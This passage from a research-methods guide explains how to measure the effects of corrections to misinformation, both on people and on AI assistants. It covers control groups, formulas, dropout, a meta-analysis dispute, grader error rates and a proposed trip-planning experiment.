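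The never-exposed group shouldn't see the correction either. In two of their experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers included people who read only the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas had been empty. These people referred to paint and gas about as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. Adding a correction-only group is therefore useful for showing how much of the claim's remaining influence could come from the correction mentioning it.

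Every group should give a belief rating, answer an inference question, and make a real choice. In the example of the crashed program, participants would rate how likely it is that a memory shortage was to blame and say what to check if the program crashes again. They could also spend part of their payment on extra memory or on a diagnostic test, and earn a bonus if the program then runs.

The belief rating should come last because it names the claim and so exposes people who had not seen it before. Ecker and colleagues put their inference questions first for this reason.

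Developers should also choose the question format before they run the test. Connor Desai and Reimers had some people type their answers and others divide ten points among four explanations. In their first pair of experiments, a plain correction significantly reduced references to paint and gas only when people typed their answers. In the second pair, it did so only when they divided points. The groups had 20 to 33 people in the first pair and 52 to 56 in the second, so chance may explain the reversal. A developer who tried both formats and reported the better result could easily report an effect that a repeat of the study would not find.

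All three groups need an immediate test and a delayed one. Prike and colleagues found that corrections shown without the original claim reduced reliance on that claim at first, but not a week later. An immediate test alone would have made these corrections look more useful than they were.

The simplest design is to test different people at each time, so that the first test can't serve as practice for the second. If the same people take both tests, the questions should change. *Effective mitigation* used different questions at each of its four measurements, partly to stop participants from just trying to be consistent. Researchers can also randomly assign the length of the delay, as *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) did. It found that simple "accuracy reminders" made the effects of corrections last longer.

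### Calculating the share of influence removed

The three averages give a simple measure of success:

share of influence removed = (uncorrected − corrected) / (uncorrected − never exposed)

In a hypothetical study, people give an average of 3.0 answers that rely on a false claim if nobody corrects it, 1.5 if they get a correction, and 0.5 if they never encountered the claim. The claim therefore added 2.5 answers. The correction removed 1.5 of those, or 60% of the claim's influence, and the remaining 40% is continued influence.

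Two weeks later, the corrected group's average has risen to 2.0 and the other two are unchanged. The correction now removes 1.0 of the 2.5 answers, or 40%, down from 60%. It has kept two thirds of its original effect.

The other groups may not stay the same, though. The table shows how changes in them affect the result.

| When | Uncorrected | Corrected | Never exposed | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
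| Immediately | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Two weeks later, other groups unchanged | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Two weeks later, uncorrected group has partly forgotten the claim | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Two weeks later, never-exposed group has heard the claim elsewhere | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 67% |

The corrected group scores 2.0 in all three delayed cases, but the share removed ranges from 25% to 67%. The 67% figure is misleading because people in the "never-exposed" group have since been exposed to the claim. The delayed test should therefore include a question about whether people have come across the claim since the first session.

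Swire-Thompson and colleagues used a different measure of fading in their month-long study, for which they needed each person's belief before the correction, immediately after it and a month later:

share of the change lost = (delayed − immediate) / (before − immediate)

With 3.0 as the starting point, this gives (2.0 − 1.5) / (3.0 − 1.5), or one third, in all three delayed cases. The measure is useful for comparing individuals. In their study, about 78% of people fell between 0 and 1, meaning their belief had partly returned. About 10% ended above their starting belief, and 12% believed the claims less after a month than immediately after the correction. But the measure can't show what would have happened without a correction, so Swire-Thompson and colleagues also included an uncorrected group.

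Small studies estimate these shares very imprecisely. If the invented study had 100 people in each group and their scores had a standard deviation of 2, a measured share of 60% could plausibly reflect a true share anywhere from about 41% to 79%. The 40% measured two weeks later would be just as uncertain, so the apparent fading could be due to chance. With 400 people in each group at each test, a drop of that size would probably be detectable.

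The share of influence removed is also unreliable when the false claim had little effect to begin with. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, people who never saw the claims averaged 5.01 on the inference questions, people who had just seen the claims averaged 5.22, and people who had just seen both claims and corrections averaged 3.49. The formula gives 1.73 / 0.21, or 824% of the influence removed. The correction clearly worked, but the percentage is meaningless because the 0.21 difference could be due to chance. A week later, the last two groups averaged 5.51 and 4.98, and the formula gives a more sensible 106%.

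A share above 100% can be correct. People who read that a claim is false have learned something that people who never saw the claim don't know, so they may rely on it even less. A developer should first run a small trial to check that the false claim affects people at all, then report the three averages along with the share.

### Results that can mislead

Researchers who study corrections often recruit people who believe the false claim, which can make a correction look more effective than it is. Some people who rate their belief in a myth at 8 out of 10 today would usually rate it at 6, and will drift back toward 6 if asked again. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose average belief falls from 8 to 5 among people who received a correction, but from 8 to 7 among similar believers who didn't. The correction accounts for two of the three points, but a researcher who looked only at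 the corrected group would attribute all three to it.

This random variation can also look like a backfire, as the earlier experiments on reliability showed. Researchers can guard against both errors by randomly assigning people to groups after selecting them, and by using several questions for each outcome. When Swire-Thompson and colleagues chose claims for their month-long study, the correlation between people's first and second ratings of a single false claim ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. When ratings were averaged over all 16 false claims, the correlation for uncorrected people was 0.93 if they rated the claims again immediately and 0.80 if they did so after a month. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* also used sets of several questions where the study it repeated had used single ones.

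Participants may also work out what the researchers hope to find. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a study of messages about climate action, repeats a warning that "virtually all participants" in some memory research correctly identified its aim. Someone who reads a correction and then a question about the same claim can easily guess which answer is expected. An uncorrected control group doesn't solve this problem, because only the corrected group sees the correction that suggests the expected answer.

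It helps to include true claims in the test, so that "false" isn't always the safe answer. Swire-Thompson and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims for this reason in their research on backfire. Researchers can also offer participants a choice with money at stake, which gives them a reason to act on what they believe. At the end, researchers can ask participants what they thought the study was about.

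A study's procedure can make corrections more memorable than they would be in ordinary use. In the month-long study, people rated how surprising they found each correction, which made them pay attention to it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated forgetting as a result. A user who skims an assistant's reply will probably remember less.

A delayed test also loses participants. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes a study that recruited 1,500 people for surveys before and after the 2024 Olympics. The main analysis included only 606 of them because the researchers removed anyone who missed a survey or failed an attention check.

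Dropouts matter most when people who forget the correction are more or less likely to drop out than people who remember it. Suppose 40 of 100 corrected people still remember the correction after two weeks. If 90% of them return for the second test but only 60% of the others do, the researchers will see 36 people who remember and 36 who don't, so they will estimate that 50% remember instead of 40%.

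Dropout can also make the groups less comparable. In Ecker and colleagues' first experiment, about a fifth of the people who saw claims or corrections did not return a week later. The never-exposed group took only the final test, so nobody in it could drop out between sessions. The researchers also recruited that group separately instead of randomly assigning people to it. It is safer to give every group the same number of sessions, with unrelated reading for the never-exposed group, and to report how many people drop out of each group.

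The questions used to measure a correction can lead people to quit the study. Of the 375 people who started Connor Desai and Reimers' second pair of experiments, 52 didn't finish, and many of them quit when they reached a question that required a typed answer.

A difference that isn't statistically significant, like the one in the study of the chatbot Drew, doesn't show that two groups are the same. To support a claim of equality, researchers should decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then use an equivalence test to check whether the real difference is smaller than that. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* used this kind of test on a correction that referred only vaguely to the false claim and offered no alternative. People who read the correction made as many references to the claim as people who had read no correction,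 and the test supported treating the two groups as equivalent.

An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects cancelling out. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports an experiment in which people read false news about a hospital, followed by a correction. The news had an average remaining effect of –0.01 on their impression of the hospital, so the paper concludes that no continued influence remained on average. But false bad news still had an effect of 0.47 in the direction of the claim, while false good news had an effect of –0.53, against the direction of the claim. Both groups therefore ended up thinking less of the hospital instead of returning to a neutral opinion.

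### A null result from corrections that worked

The dispute over science misinformation mentioned earlier stems from a similar cancellation. Chan and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.11 (plausible range –0.04 to 0.26) and concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were on average unsuccessful. Butler and colleagues accepted the data but objected to how Chan and Albarracín had combined them.

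For each experiment, Chan and Albarracín calculated one or both of the differences below. The third column applies them to the invented study.

| Effect | Comparison | Size | Sign in the combined average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Uncorrected minus corrected | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | Positive |
| Persistence | Corrected minus never exposed | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | Negative |

(If an experiment followed the same people throughout, they used ratings from before the claim, after the claim and after the correction instead of three groups.)

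They then pooled all the positive and negative numbers into what they called the debunking effect. In the invented study, +1.5 and –1.0 average only 0.25, although the correction removed 60% of the claim's influence. Two weeks later, the numbers are +1.0 and –1.5, which average –0.25. Chan and Albarracín write that a negative result would signal a backfire. But the corrected group still relies on the claim less than the uncorrected group does, so the correction has not backfired by the usual definition.

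A debunking effect of zero means the correction removed half the influence, as in the earlier example with 3 points removed and 3 left. If a correction did nothing, the corrected and uncorrected groups would score the same, and the debunking effect would be clearly negative.

Simmons (2025) made the same objection in *Meaningless Means #4*, comparing the method to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five they failed to lose. When Simmons averaged the two kinds of result separately, the correction effect was 0.48 and the persistence effect was –0.39, both clearly different from zero. The combined average was slightly positive largely because the data contained more correction effects than persistence effects, so it depended partly on which comparison researchers chose.

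Chan and Albarracín replied to Simmons with similar figures, 0.39 and –0.34, from a different statistical model. They wrote that they had combined the effects using established multivariate methods instead of averaging them. This makes little practical difference, since Simmons found that a simple average of all the effects also comes to 0.11. Chan and Albarracín also wrote that their result means only that corrections "do not fare well against the misinformation", not that they have no success.

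Chan and Albarracín give better reasons for combining the effects in their published reply to Butler and colleagues. Only 28% of the experiments measured both correction and persistence, while 45% measured only correction and 27% only persistence, so pooling allowed them to use all the data. They also found signs that researchers publish too few studies in which corrections fail, and too few in which false claims have little lasting effect. These biases push the combined average in opposite directions, and the pooled results looked more balanced.

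But even with this balance, the combined number doesn't measure whether corrections work. Pooling could also distort comparisons between topics, which were the main purpose of the meta-analysis. If researchers on one topic mostly measured correction and those on another mostly measured persistence, corrections would appear to work better on the first topic even if they worked equally well on both.

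The two sides also disagree about whether the result misled other researchers. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis had used it as evidence that corrections are ineffective. Chan and Albarracín accept only six, mostly because they exclude papers that used "debunking effect" in its technical sense. One excluded paper states that debunking false information is "rarely effective at best", which few readers would take to mean that corrections remove about half of a claim's influence.

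Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but the average debunking effect became statistically significant with some other methods. This further weakens the null result but doesn't answer the main objection, because a significant effect would still average what the corrections achieved with what they failed to achieve.

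Butler and colleagues are right about what the null result means, and Chan and Albarracín are right that reporting only the correction effect can hide how much influence remains. Dividing 0.39 by the sum of 0.39 and 0.34 suggests that corrections removed about 53% of the influence, but this is a rough estimate because the two averages come largely from different experiments. A study with all three groups can report both effects and calculate the share removed directly.

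### Scoring the assistant

Tests of how well an assistant handles false premises also need controls, so a developer should include true premises on the same topics and report the two sets of results separately. Some of the true premises should sound strange, because otherwise an assistant could score well by rejecting whatever sounds strange. Half of the test questions can have false premises, since the developer can later weight the results to match the proportion in real conversations.

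The test also needs many true premises to detect a low rate of false corrections. An assistant that rejects none of 100 true premises could still have a real error rate of about 3%. In the earlier base-rate example, that rate would produce about 28 false corrections alongside the 40 right ones.

When testing how an assistant responds to objections, a developer should report how many right answers become wrong and how many wrong answers become right, because the two can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Some objections should contain good evidence, some bad evidence and some none, so that an assistant can't do well by always giving in or never giving in.

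Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, which creates a version of regression to the mean. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and a tester selects the occasions when it was wrong, about 60% of new attempts will be right without any self-correction. The tester should therefore also ask for a second answer without objecting to the first, and compare the results with those that follow an objection.

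A tester can check whether an old assumption still affects the assistant's work by comparing the corrected conversation with a new one in which the user states the right requirement from the start. The work should be equally good in both. The test cases have to give different results under the old and new assumptions. For example, if the assistant had confused the order of day and month, the invoice date 03/04/2026 would reveal whether it still does, but 25/04/2026 might not, because 25 can only be a day. The tester should also check everything that depended on the old assumption, including saved notes, and whether the assistant damaged anything that was already right.

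Developers often use another language model to grade the replies, but when a problem is rare, the grader's false flags can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 2% of an assistant's replies are contaminated, and the grader flags 90% of these but also 5% of the clean replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 18 contaminated ones and 49 clean ones. The measured contamination rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the real one.

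People should therefore grade a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged replies, without seeing the model's verdicts or knowing which version of the assistant wrote each reply. If *s* is the share of real cases that the model correctly flags and *w* is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, a better estimate of the true rate is (reported rate − *w*) / (*s* − *w*). Here that is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. For medical or legal replies, the graders need to be experts, because non-experts may make the same mistakes as the model.

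### One test for the user and the assistant

Most studies measure either what people believe after a correction or what a model does after one, but in real use the two affect each other. The following test, which nobody appears to have run in this form, would measure both in the same conversations.

Participants use a working assistant to plan a day trip for an invented cycling club, choosing between a ferry and a train. They earn a bonus if the club could make the trip they book. The ferry doesn't take bicycles. The researchers write the assistant's first statement about this and control which documents arrive later. The assistant writes everything else. The researchers randomly assign participants to five groups.

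| Group | Assistant's first statement | What arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | Nothing about bicycles | Ferry rules without the page on bicycles |
| Uncorrected | The ferry takes bicycles | Ferry rules without the page on bicycles |
| Corrected | The ferry takes bicycles | Full rules, which ban bicycles |
| Right from the start | The ferry doesn't take bicycles | Full rules |
| Right but challenged | The ferry doesn't take bicycles | Full rules, and a club member's message insisting that bicycles are allowed |

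In the corrected group, the assistant may clearly withdraw its claim, mention the ban without admitting the mistake, or miss the page altogether. The analysis should include all of these conversations. Leaving out those in which it missed the page would make the assistant look better than it is and make the groups no longer comparable.

After the conversation, half the participants in each group choose a route, answer inference questions and rate their belief. The other half do this only two weeks later, when the same club wants another trip. They first choose without help, then plan the trip with the assistant and its saved notes. This order shows what participants remember before the assistant can remind or mislead them.

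The researchers also check whether the assistant's itinerary, packing list and message to club members are still based on the ferry taking bicycles. They can then combine the results for each person. The table shows invented results for 200 people in the corrected group after two weeks.

| | Assistant's new plan is right | Assistant's new plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the right route alone | 120 | 30 |
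| User chose the wrong route alone | 40 | 10 |

Of these users, 75% chose correctly and 80% got a correct plan, but only 60% did both. The two separate percentages couldn't have shown this, since they fit any joint result from 55% to 75%. The 30 users in the top right cell remembered the correction but got a faulty plan, so the developer should look for contamination in the assistant's notes. The 40 in the bottom left had a sound plan but had forgotten the ban or never absorbed it. They need a clearer correction or a reminder, particularly if they might book without opening the assistant.

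Researchers can also calculate the share of influence removed for users' choices, but the best baseline here is the group that had the right information from the start. Suppose 70% of the uncorrected group chose the ferry, compared with 25% of the corrected group and 10% of the group with the right information. The correction then removed 45 of the 60 percentage points of avoidable error, or 75%. The never-exposed group is still useful for checking that the false claim changed people's choices. Researchers should use a trial run to adjust the fares until about half of that group chooses the ferry, which leaves room for a change in either direction.

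The challenged group shows what happens when the assistant should stand by its answer. If 10% of people choose the ferry when nobody disputes the ban and 22% do after the club member's message, the challenge has misled about one person in eight. The researchers can then check how many of those people's assistants gave way. An assistant that withdraws claims too readily might do well in the corrected group but would do badly in this one.

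The researchers should invent the ferry and its rules, because the uncorrected group will believe something false for up to two weeks. At the end, they should tell everyone, including the people who don't return for the second session, which statements were false.
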